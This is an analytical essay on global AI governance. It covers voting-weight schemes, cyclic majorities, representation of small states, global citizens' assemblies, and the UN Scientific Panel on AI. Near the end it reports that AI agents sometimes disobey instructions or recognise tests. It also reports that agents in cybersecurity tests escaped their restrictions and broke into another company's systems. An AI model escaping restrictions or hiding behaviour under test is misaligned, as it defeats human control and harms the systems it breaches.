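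This result depends partly on where one draws the boundary. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which is also open to all, scores +1 and the OECD principles score −1, yet Guey and colleagues describe UNESCO as near the centre and the OECD as part of the Western cluster. The index is also lopsided, since a text that fully emphasised all five principles would score +1 instead of 0. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally test agreement between coders and that other readers might score the documents differently. They also compared WAICO's broad founding statement with treaties that had already been through negotiation. Only the OECD principles counted as open by capability, so the study provides little evidence about that entry rule.

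Before the WAICO agreement was signed, Guey and colleagues gave the organization one point out of five for formal structure. It now has a charter, voting rules and a defined membership, which raise its score to at least three, and a working secretariat and a budget would bring it to five. They correctly predicted that most members would be developing countries, that the agreement would have no values test, and that there would be little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, although Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. China's earlier announcements had made these predictions fairly safe. Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's convention, so the two entry rules have not yet divided states into separate groups.

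### Counting votes

The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote and decides important questions by a two-thirds majority of those voting, which is 129 states if all vote. The 129 least populous members have about 720 million people, or 8.7% of humanity. The 65 least populous, enough to block such a decision, have under 1%. These are extreme cases, since small states differ too much to vote as one bloc, but they show how unequally people can be represented when states have equal votes.

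| Rule, if all 193 states vote | Smallest share of humanity that could pass a decision | Smallest share that could block one |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of states | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Two-thirds of states | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| More than half of population | About 50% | About 50% |
| More than half of states and of population | About 50% | 3.4% |
| Two-thirds of states and of population | About 67% | 0.9% |
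| Consensus | 100% | 0.0001% (Tuvalu) |

Allocating votes by population would shift power to a few governments. India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil would have more than half the votes, and India and China together could block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority. Each government would also cast votes on behalf of people who opposed it or had no chance to choose it, which is one reason some designers want citizens' assemblies as well.

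Weighting votes by financial contribution reassures the states that pay. At the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and the biggest decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. A draft charter for President Trump's Board of Peace linked membership to money more crudely, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump wants nations to pay US$1bil to stay on his peace board* (2026). Members would normally serve for up to three years, but a state that gave more than $1 billion in the first year would be exempt from that limit.

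Allocating votes by compute would favour the leading AI states even more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%. With votes in those proportions, the United States could reach a two-thirds majority by itself. The rule would also reward states for building more data centres, even though the regime may want to limit them.

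A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts, such as one of states and one of population. For most EU decisions, a Commission proposal needs the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Counting both states and people prevents many small states from imposing a rule on most of humanity, and a few very populous states from imposing one on most states. But each additional test gives opponents another way to block a proposal, as the table shows, so a double simple majority suits routine decisions better than a double two-thirds majority.

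A veto lets one state block a decision that all the others support. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have one, and leading AI states may demand the same as a condition of joining. A veto would be less harmful if it covered only new duties. If it also covered findings about breaches, a state that broke the rules could protect itself by blocking the finding against it.

Consensus formally gives every member a kind of veto. The UN climate conferences work this way because their members have never agreed on a voting rule. A small state can hold up a text, though it may struggle to resist pressure from a larger one for long. WAICO's fallback vote weakens holdouts because a two-thirds majority can eventually decide without them.

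In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the UN Panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (AP, 2026). The American delegate said her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The majority could appoint the Panel but couldn't make the United States, which has the strongest AI companies, cooperate with it.

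The second vote was much closer. In November a General Assembly committee passed a Russian resolution on the UN's AI work by 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to Kommersant, a Russian newspaper. The 79 votes were a clear majority of those cast, but came from only 41% of the UN's members. The resolution would have failed under WAICO's two-thirds rule, which would have required 91 of the 136 votes cast. Yet its supporters included Brazil, China and India, according to TASS. Together with Russia, those countries have 39% of the world's people. The full Assembly votes on the resolution in December.

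### Penrose's square-root rule

In 1946, the British geneticist Lionel Penrose made a mathematical argument for a compromise between one vote per state and one vote per person. He proposed weighting each state's vote by the square root of its population, so that every citizen in the world would have the same chance of changing the result.

Suppose each country holds a yes-or-no vote, and its delegate to a world body casts the country's whole weight for the side that wins at home. A citizen can affect the world body's decision only if their vote decides the national result and their country's weight decides the result in the world body.

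A single vote is decisive at home if everyone else splits evenly. Penrose assumed that people vote independently, as if each were tossing a fair coin. In a country of three, the other two voters split evenly half the time. In a country of five, the other four do so 6/16, or 37.5%, of the time. For a large number of voters n, the probability is approximately √(2/(πn)). With 101 voters, this gives 7.9%, close to the exact 8.0%. The chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the population, so a citizen of a country with four times as many people has half the chance of casting a decisive vote.

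If the world body has many members and none of them dominates, a country's chance of being decisive there is roughly proportional to its voting weight, w. The influence of each of its citizens is then proportional to w/√n, where n is the country's population. For citizens of every country to have equal influence, w must be proportional to √n.

| | India | United States | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|
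| Population, mid-2025 | 1,464 million | 347 million | 9,500 |
| Chance that one vote decides at home | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 120 |
| Share of world votes: one state, one vote | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of world votes: square root | 4.6% | 2.3% | 0.01% |
| Share of world votes: population | 17.8% | 4.2% | 0.0001% |

India has more than four times as many people as the United States but gets only about twice the voting weight. It has over 150,000 times as many people as Tuvalu but gets about 390 times the weight. For simplicity, these figures treat every inhabitant as a voter.

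Gelman, Katz and Bafumi challenged the coin-toss assumption in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004). If Indians voted like independent coin tosses, the yes share would typically fall within about a thousandth of a percentage point of 50%. Real voters respond to the same news, parties and economic conditions, so they tend to vote alike, and even a large country can easily produce a lopsided result. Using data from American and European elections, Gelman and colleagues found that the chance of casting a decisive vote is roughly proportional to 1/n, not 1/√n. An Indian's vote at home is then much less likely to be decisive than Penrose supposed. Replacing 1/√n with 1/n in the last step of his argument gives weights proportional to population.

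The objection removes most of the case for the square root as a formula for equal influence. That case was already weak for countries whose delegates do not answer to voters. A square-root rule can still be a reasonable compromise, because it gives small states a larger share of the votes than they would get in proportion to population, and large states a larger share than they would get under one vote per state. Poland argued for it in the EU's treaty negotiations in 2007 and lost. The United States would be hard to persuade, since it would get 2.3% of the votes on a technology that its companies lead.

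### Majorities that run in a circle

Some voting problems remain even when votes are weighted. Suppose three blocs with equal votes must choose among strict limits on advanced AI, shared access to it, and no rules. The first fears an accident, the second has no leading developers and fears being excluded, and the third has them and fears losing its lead.

| | Cautious bloc | Access-seeking bloc | Developer bloc |
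|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Strict limits | Shared access | No rules |
| Second choice | Shared access | No rules | Strict limits |
| Last choice | No rules | Strict limits | Shared access |

Strict limits beat shared access by two blocs to one, because the developer bloc would rather accept limits than give its technology away. Shared access beats having no rules, also by two to one. But having no rules beats strict limits, because the access-seeking bloc prefers no rules to rules that exclude it. Each option loses to one of the others, so there is no stable majority choice. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this problem in 1785.

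Whoever sets the order of voting can then choose the result, because the option that enters last wins as long as the blocs vote for what they actually prefer in each round. If the first vote is between strict limits and shared access, strict limits win and then lose to having no rules. If it is between shared access and having no rules, shared access wins and then loses to strict limits. If it is between strict limits and having no rules, having no rules wins and then loses to shared access.

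Blocs that think ahead may vote differently. In the first of these orders, the cautious bloc foresees that strict limits would lose in the final round, so it votes for shared access from the start and avoids the outcome it likes least. This defeats the chair's plan, but a chair who expects the blocs to think ahead can still get any of the three results by choosing a different order.

A two-thirds requirement would not end the cycle, since two of three equal blocs have exactly two-thirds of the votes. Consensus would end it, but only by leaving the existing situation in place. That is the developer bloc's first choice, so consensus is not a neutral procedure when there are no rules yet.

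Cycles may not be common. If each of three blocs ranked three options at random, a cycle would appear about 6% of the time. There would be none if every bloc judged the options on a single scale from loose to strict and preferred whichever was closest to its own position. AI makes cycles more likely because it involves at least two disputes, over how much to restrict the technology and over who gets it. Members could vote on the two separately, but they would lose the chance to trade a concession on one for a gain on the other.

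The chair's powers therefore deserve as much attention as the voting formula. According to Magliveras, the WAICO agreement does not specify them, which leaves them to the rules of procedure. The Board of Peace draft, by contrast, requires the chairman's approval for the agenda. It would be safer to rotate the chair, let any sufficiently large group of members add an option, and fix the order of votes before anyone knows what the options are.

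### What equal votes leave out

At the conference that followed the WAICO signing, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. Many nations don't have one. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 took part in none.

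A country with a seat may have too few delegates to use it effectively. If a negotiation has eight working groups that meet at the same time, a two-person delegation can follow only two of them, while a rich country can send a specialist to each. The working groups have usually settled most of the text before the full membership votes, so the small delegation has an equal vote on a document it did little to write.

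Travel costs add to the problem. If a trip costs $5,000 per person, sending three people to four meetings a year costs $60,000 for one AI body and $420,000 for seven, excluding salaries. The UN pays for up to five representatives of each of the least developed countries to attend the General Assembly's regular session, and an AI regime could do the same for its working groups. Online meetings would save money, but they would not replace the informal talks in which delegations often make deals.

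Technical advice is harder to supply. Delegates may have to decide how much computing power should trigger a safety test, or whether a company's evaluation is convincing. Without their own advisers, they will probably rely on a larger ally or on the companies themselves. President Xi Jinping has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That would be seven or eight places a year for each of the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, if the places were spread evenly. Even this could help a small ministry, but officials trained by only one sponsor may also adopt its assumptions. SESEC asks whether WAICO's open membership will bring real pluralism or only spread standards led by China.

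Trade law offers one model for more independent help. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law in Geneva has given poorer countries cheap legal advice since 2001, so they do not have to rely on a rival country's lawyers. A similar centre for AI could employ engineers as well as lawyers and keep its advice confidential. Countries can also pool their people, as small island states do in climate negotiations. If ten countries with two delegates each agreed on a common position beforehand, they could put two people in each of the eight working groups and have four left over.

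In the white paper *Voice and Access in AI* (2024), Adan, Trager and colleagues write about what they call the Global AI Majority, the people of Africa, Latin America, South and Southeast Asia, and parts of Eastern Europe, who have little part in developing or governing advanced AI. They trace this partly to scarce computing power, training data dominated by English, and the concentration of skilled people and companies in a few countries. States with frontier developers also restrict access because they fear misuse, so a demand for open access alone is unlikely to succeed.

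Adan and colleagues propose finding areas where the interests of both sides align, building participation into the design of institutions, and assuring frontier states that wider access will be safe. They also compare several routes to access, from countries building their own models to controlled use of models that companies already run. Controlled use is much cheaper, but it lets the owner cut a country off. They are right to treat voice and access together, because a government that depends on another state for its AI may hesitate to vote against it.

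To show whether these arrangements worked, a secretariat could publish which states spoke, proposed changes and got them into the final text. If 150 countries attended with equal votes but the same 20 wrote nearly all the amendments, the others would have very little influence, and attendance lists would not show this.

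## Hearing people as well as governments

More advisers and travel money would help a small delegation take part, but it would still speak for a government, whose goals for AI may be quite different from those of its people.

Many governments don't have to find out what their people think, because voters can't remove the leaders who instruct their country's diplomats. The *Democracy Report 2025* from the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, estimated that 72% of the world's people live in autocracies. A government that uses AI to watch its critics also has reason to oppose rules on surveillance.

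Elections only partly solve the problem, because a delegate casts one vote for a whole country. Suppose 60% of people in every country want strict limits on advanced AI and 40% don't. All 193 delegates could vote for strict limits, and the count would not reflect the views of 3.3 billion people. Groups that are a minority everywhere are the least well represented. Translators who are losing work to AI may have more in common with translators abroad than with their own trade ministry, but no delegation represents them.

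Governments seem to have different priorities from other groups. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the first Global Dialogue, and IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. But people who write to the UN are not typical of the public.

Governments also depend on AI companies for cloud services, investment and advice. According to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*, the UN's telecommunications agency set up an AI commission this summer with the head of Salesforce as co-chair. Its members include the heads of Amazon and Nvidia, as well as officials from Namibia and Nigeria. The companies have knowledge that governments need, but they also have a stake in the rules.

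*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025), a study for the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that about 70% thought AI needed regulation. It used online panels, which tend to miss poorer and less connected people. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly 8 in 10 people in the United States think regulation is urgent, but that few agree on what should come first. In a Swiss survey by EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, far more people trusted the national authorities (42%) than technology companies (10%). Surveys can show that people want rules, but they give little evidence of which rules people would choose after hearing the drawbacks of each.

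### Landemore's global assembly

Citizens' assemblies are meant to answer that second question. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, pay them, and give them time to hear evidence and argue before they make recommendations. DemNext's *Impact Report 2025* (2025) puts the usual size at 20 to 200 people, who meet for at least five or six days over three to six months. The OECD had counted nearly 600 such exercises by 2020, almost all of them local or national.

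Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants one for the whole world. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), which she wrote with Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, begins with a promise that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September to give independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems. The heads of both companies also said that development should slow. Landemore and Tang argue that the companies still can't slow down, because Washington and Beijing each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage, and American companies use that fear to argue against regulation at home.

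Landemore and Tang see both races as problems of trust, which game theorists call stag hunts, not as prisoner's dilemmas. Each side would hold back if it were sure the other would. They say this assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators who work for a laboratory and judge it by limits it set itself can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both laboratories and governments.

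The argument depends on governments preferring mutual restraint. A government that expects to win the race safely is still in a prisoner's dilemma, and a trusted witness won't change its mind. An assembly also couldn't inspect a data centre. At most, it could decide which limits the evaluators should apply and say publicly whether it believed their reports.

Two of Landemore's other essays describe how a global assembly on AI might come about. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposes that the UN commission the assembly and that separate groups, including AI leaders and experts on participation, design and run it. Former members of citizens' assemblies would help govern the process, with a balance between richer and poorer regions. The global assembly would set boundaries for AI and write a bill of rights, and local assemblies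 would turn these into policy.

By this summer Landemore thought there might not be time for that. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she proposes starting with a mass consultation through the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people already use, which could produce a draft within months. People would then test and revise the draft in online discussions with AI facilitators. National assemblies and, where possible, referendums would follow, and a final global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the result.

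Landemore asks AI companies to provide resources for the early stages and governments to fund the assemblies. The outcome would have the same kind of authority as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which campaigners and governments cite. She adds that states that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips. But somebody would have to impose those losses, and the United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so it would be hard to threaten with a shortage. The funding plan is also awkward, because if evaluators hired by the laboratories can't reassure a rival, a consultation that runs on the laboratories' own models may not either. Landemore answers that the UN would convene the final assembly, which would keep the companies from owning the process.

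### What organisers have tried

The closest precedent is the 2021 Global Assembly on climate change. Its organisers used a lottery to pick 100 points on a map, favouring densely populated areas, and asked local groups to recruit several candidates near each one. A second lottery, balanced for characteristics such as age and sex, selected 100 members, who met online and wrote a declaration for that year's UN climate conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres praised the project, but Internazionale's *Come governare le ia* (2026) accepts that the declaration had no effect and blames the politicians, who had never promised to answer it.

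| Exercise | Who took part | How | What happened to the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Assembly, 2021 | 100 people chosen by lot worldwide | Online discussion | No effect on the climate talks |
| Conference on the Future of Europe, 2021–22 | 800 people chosen by lot; 700,000 at events | Four panels, events and a website | EU leaders had no duty to adopt them |
| Meta forum on bullying in virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Small online groups | Advice to one company |
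| Meta forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | Over 1,000 people each time, from several countries | Group discussion | Advice to one company |
| Anthropic interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | One-to-one interviews with an AI system | A small team still wrote Claude's next constitution |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | More than 1,500 submissions | Written comments | Material for a meeting that can't bind anyone |

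The AI exercises have reached far more people than the climate assembly did, but none combined a worldwide lottery with discussion and a duty on governments to respond. Anthropic interviewed 81,000 users of its own product, which most people have never used, so the results don't have the margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points that a random sample of that size would have. In a smaller experiment in 2023, the company went further in one respect by training a model on principles from about 1,000 Americans. Landemore reports that this model was less biased in some areas than the standard version.

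A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly has existed since September 2024, with support from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, according to Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race*. It now backs the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make public deliberation part of the UN's Global Dialogue. The campaign published a white paper in July and has since been designing a toolkit for community assemblies.

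### How well 1,000 people can represent 8.2 billion

In an assembly of 1,000 people drawn from 8.2 billion, each member represents 8.2 million. If the draw is purely random, the margin of error for a yes-or-no question is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points. If half of humanity favours a pause in AI development, about 95 of every 100 such assemblies would begin with between 47% and 53% in favour. The size of the world's population hardly affects the margin, which is why 1,000 people can be enough. With 100 members, as in 2021, the margin is about 10 points.

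Individual countries are another matter.

| | Expected seats out of 1,000 | Chance of no seat | Margin for that country's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| India (1,464 million people) | 179 | Almost none | 7 points |
| United States (347 million) | 42 | Almost none | 15 points |
| A country of 8.2 million | 1 | 37% | Too few members to tell |
| A country of one million | 0.12 | 89% | Too few members to tell |

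About 90 UN members have fewer than 8.2 million people. The assembly would need 8,200 members for a country of one million to expect one seat.

Organisers can stratify the draw, which means fixing each region's number of seats in advance and holding a separate lottery in each. Otherwise chance could easily give the United States anything from 30 to 55 seats. Stratifying also makes the result a little more accurate if regions disagree. If support for a pause is 70% in half of the world and 30% in the other half, the margin of error falls from 3.1 points to 2.8. But seats set aside for a region don't guarantee one to each country in it, or to minorities within those countries. Organisers could give small states extra seats, but they would have to give those members' votes less weight when estimating world opinion.

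Stratifying by region also doesn't correct for differences in who accepts an invitation. If half of humanity were worried about AI, and 6% of worried people accepted an invitation but only 4% of the rest did, worried people would fill 60% of the seats. That 10-point error is three times the sampling margin, and sending more invitations would not reduce it. Organisers can correct for it only by asking people about their views beforehand and balancing the assembly accordingly.

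The 3-point margin applies to the opinions that members arrive with. Members influence each other once they start talking, so their final vote is less precise than a vote of 1,000 people who decided separately. A 52–48 result would be almost no evidence of which side most of humanity would take.

### From the invitation to the reply

No complete register of the world's people exists, so a global lottery has to rely on local organisations, as the one in 2021 did. These organisations may approach people they already know. Pay, childcare and a borrowed computer make it easier for others to accept an invitation. To check whether the selection worked, organisers could publish each region's acceptance rate and compare members' initial views with those in a separate random survey.

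Roughly 1.5 billion people speak English, so more than 800 of the 1,000 members probably would not speak it. Meta's 2022 forum worked in 19 languages, and AI translation makes a much longer list affordable. Translation errors can still matter. Spanish and Chinese, for example, each commonly use a single word for both "safety" and "security", so members could agree to a text while picturing different dangers. Translating each recommendation back into the members' languages before the final vote would catch some of these misunderstandings. AI summaries need checking as well. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 AI models with opinion surveys and found that the models often reflect a narrower range of moral views than people hold. Weinberg (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, warns that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies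 on AI.

Whoever chooses the experts who brief a citizens' assembly can influence its conclusions. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, an American proposal published by Tech Policy Press, would give 100 citizens three months of briefing, with materials from experts in government and industry, the two groups the citizens are supposed to check. A global assembly could let opposing sides each name experts and let members call their own. It could also test whether the choice of experts matters by randomly splitting its members into two groups of 500 and giving each different experts. If the groups' votes differed by more than about 6 percentage points, the difference would probably be due to the briefings rather than chance.

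Members from repressive states face a danger that the others don't. If V-Dem's estimate still holds, about 720 of the 1,000 members would live in autocracies, so leaving them out would exclude most of humanity. Some members would say only what their government wanted to hear, and some governments would try to choose the members themselves. Landemore (2023), in *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI*, suggests cryptographic methods that confirm a person's identity without collecting data about them. These can protect a ballot, but not a member whose neighbours know she spends her weekends at the assembly. Secret votes and unpublished names would help. Organisers should also avoid publishing results by country, since that would reveal the vote of anyone who is their country's only member. These precautions could make it harder to win public support, because *Reimagining Democracy for AI*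 argues that an assembly gains support when people can watch others like themselves learn and change their minds.

The 2021 assembly failed at the last step. Irish assemblies led to referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion because politicians took up their recommendations. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention unfiltered, but he rejected three of them almost at once. For AI, states could each agree in advance to reply in writing within six months, accepting or rejecting every recommendation and giving reasons, and then to defend the reply at the Global Dialogue. If most of the replies were identical or never came, the duty to reply would have failed.

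### Expertise and authority

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but that a technical emergency needs specialists and a faster decision. It proposes this division in answer to critics who say that ordinary people don't understand advanced AI well enough to set its pace. The division is sensible but harder to apply than it sounds. An assembly might accept no more than a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and evaluators might be unable to measure a risk that small. Members would do better to set conditions that somebody can check, such as no further training until outside testers have shown that they can stop the system.

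Sceptics might also expect members to defer to whatever most experts think. An assembly that did so would add little new judgement, but its agreement could still make a policy easier for the public to accept.

The objection that nobody authorised these people is harder to answer. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat, but an equal chance is not consent, and the public can't vote members out. Landemore replies that most early democratic constitutions were written without women, and that later generations corrected them instead of discarding them. But those generations had parliaments and courts where they could demand changes, and no equivalent exists at the global level. *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, favours research on lasting democratic publics over research on temporary assemblies. A union or political party can keep pressing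 its demands for years after an assembly would have disbanded.

A citizens' assembly could get its authority from the bodies that have to act on its advice. States could create one by treaty or by a General Assembly vote, and a company could write one into its charter. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed that OpenAI do the latter, with the assembly replacing the appointed board members or sitting alongside them, according to Democracy Without Borders. For a global regime, a right to put questions on the agenda and receive a reasoned answer is easier to justify than a power to bind governments, and it would leave elected governments answerable to their own voters for their decisions.

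## Building a shared scientific assessment

Citizens' assemblies and diplomats both need to know what AI systems can do and how reliably people can control them. AI companies hold much of the evidence, and most governments employ few people who can interpret it. A scientific panel can give every country the same account of what researchers know and what they still dispute. The UN Panel, which began work in 2026, is the first permanent UN body assigned to do this for AI.

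### The mandate

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, created both the Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they represent neither a government nor an employer. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution doesn't require anyone to publish these disclosures.

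The Panel reviews existing research and does none of its own. It must give the Global Dialogue one summary report a year and may add shorter thematic briefs. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can describe the likely effects of a rule but can't tell governments to adopt it. The resolution also excludes military AI from the Panel's scope, so the Panel can't assess some of the uses that rival states fear most.

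The Secretary-General must support the Panel "within existing resources", and the UN is short of money. The Panel therefore relies on staff lent by UN agencies and on voluntary contributions, which must be public. Oweke, a former G77 negotiator on AI, reports in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments wanted the agencies to stick to logistics because the agencies compete with each other for money and for control of AI policy. The agencies were more involved than that in the Panel's first report, which credits nine rapporteurs from UN bodies and three people from the UN's university who helped with drafting, though these three answered to the Panel on content.

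The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, and includes companies and campaigners as well as governments. Its two co-chairs write a non-binding summary. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting must also consult governments and try to agree on priorities for international AI governance.

### Choosing 40 people

According to the UN's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied during a five-week open call, or about 65 for each of the 40 seats. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, and Secretary-General António Guterres put forward a single list of 19 women and 21 men. They came from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

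The General Assembly had created the Panel by consensus, but the United States demanded a recorded vote on its members. Two countries voted against the list, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to the Russian member, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The American delegate called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and complained that the selection was not transparent.

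The charge of overreach is weak, since the Panel can't regulate anything or even recommend a rule. The complaint about selection is stronger, because there were 65 applicants for each seat and broad criteria such as expertise and geographical balance left Guterres wide discretion. The Assembly voted on his list as a whole.

### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met on 3 March and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. Its main finding was that AI is advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern it. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can finish has been doubling every four to seven months. Tests are also becoming less informative,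 because models may have memorised the answers or may recognise that they are being tested.

The Panel also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may miss their chance while waiting for it. Power over the technology is also concentrated. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, and only 13 of the 107 came from outside the United States and China.

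The evidence conflicts on some questions. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The Panel suggested that the countries' different institutions may explain this and declined to predict AI's overall effect on jobs. It also found little evidence on whether existing AI rules work.

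The UN sent the report to all 193 member states before the Dialogue opened on 6 July, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The co-chairs called it a common baseline for the talks, according to Mila, a Canadian AI institute. A ministry with no AI specialists could read the same findings as the US or Chinese government, but it had only five days to turn them into a negotiating position. The next annual report is due for the New York meeting in May 2027. Publishing it two months early would probably help small delegations more than adding chapters would.

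### The climate and biodiversity panels

Supporters often compare the Panel with two older bodies, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its equivalent for biodiversity, IPBES. Governments play a much larger part in both than in the Panel. They help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports.

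| | Climate panel | Biodiversity panel | UN Panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between assessments | 6–7 years | About 3 years | 1 year | About 1 year |
| Who approves the summary? | Governments, line by line | Governments | The Panel's members | The experts who write it |
| What else do governments do? | Choose questions, review drafts | Choose questions, review drafts | Appoint members, give views on progress | Nominate advisers |

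A six-year cycle would be too slow for advanced AI. Even at the slower rate the Panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI can finish would grow more than a thousandfold in that time. It would grow about threefold between yearly reports, so parts of each report will be out of date before the next one. The thematic briefs are meant to fill the gaps between reports.

The Panel gains this speed largely by doing less review. For the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments from experts and governments. The UN Panel may consult outside experts informally, but it published its first report with wider consultation still to come. A month of public comment on each annual draft would catch many errors with only a modest delay.

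All three panels depend on unpaid labour. Climate and biodiversity authors volunteer their time, and resolution 79/325 does not provide for paying the AI experts. A member who attended the three-day meeting and half of the 60 online meetings, at two hours each, would spend about 84 hours in meetings, not counting any time spent writing. Large universities and technology companies can spare an employee for that long more easily than a small university in a poor country. Without pay, a panel with members from every region may still get most of its text from a few regions.

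### Independence and influence

A government that has approved a summary line by line can't easily dismiss it later. But line-by-line approval also lets governments remove what they dislike. In 2014 they cut charts of emissions by countries' income level from an IPCC summary, although the full report kept them. Approval doesn't guarantee support. In 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" an IPCC report at that year's climate conference, two months after governments had approved its summary.

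Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the AI Panel. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted a limited channel for guiding the Panel and more say over nominations, while richer countries opposed any government influence. The richer countries largely won. The UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings, and member states have no vote on the text.

This independence proved useful in September, when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests had escaped their restrictions and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* concluded that stopping these agents did not show that people could control more capable ones. If every government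 had needed to approve the text, the United States could have delayed criticism of one of its leading companies.

The brief listed options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power but made no recommendations. Guterres then backed the findings and called for a new international body to set AI standards, according to Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up with smarter AI agents*. This division of labour is sensible because a government can reject his proposal and still accept the Panel's evidence.

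However, the Panel's independence makes it easier for governments to ignore its findings, because they did not ask the questions. Governments could submit questions and comment publicly on drafts, while Panel members kept the final say over the answers. This would give governments some stake in a report without letting any of them remove text from it. The Panel has already offered to take on tasks that member states set.

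### The International AI Safety Report

Before the Panel existed, the countries at Britain's 2023 AI summit had commissioned another assessment, the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The writers had full discretion over the content. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

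The Safety Report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. The UN Panel must cover these subjects as well as health, farming, jobs, culture and human rights, with fewer than half as many experts. The Safety Report can therefore go deeper on technical risk, but it has a weaker claim to represent the world because Britain hosts it, whereas the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel.

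The Safety Report and the Panel are not fully independent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, and the Panel cites the Safety Report as evidence. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate sources would be. The Panel could benefit from the overlap by relying openly on the Safety Report for technical risk and spending more of its own time on countries and languages that most AI research neglects.

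### Employers and funders

Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN pre umelú inteligenciu*, a Slovak news agency report, names a research head at Google DeepMind and a scientist at Microsoft. Guterres replied that all members act as private individuals, and each has promised not to take instructions from anyone. But employees don't need instructions to know which findings would hurt their employer. The limit of two members per affiliation offers little protection, since 20 companies could fill the Panel without exceeding it.

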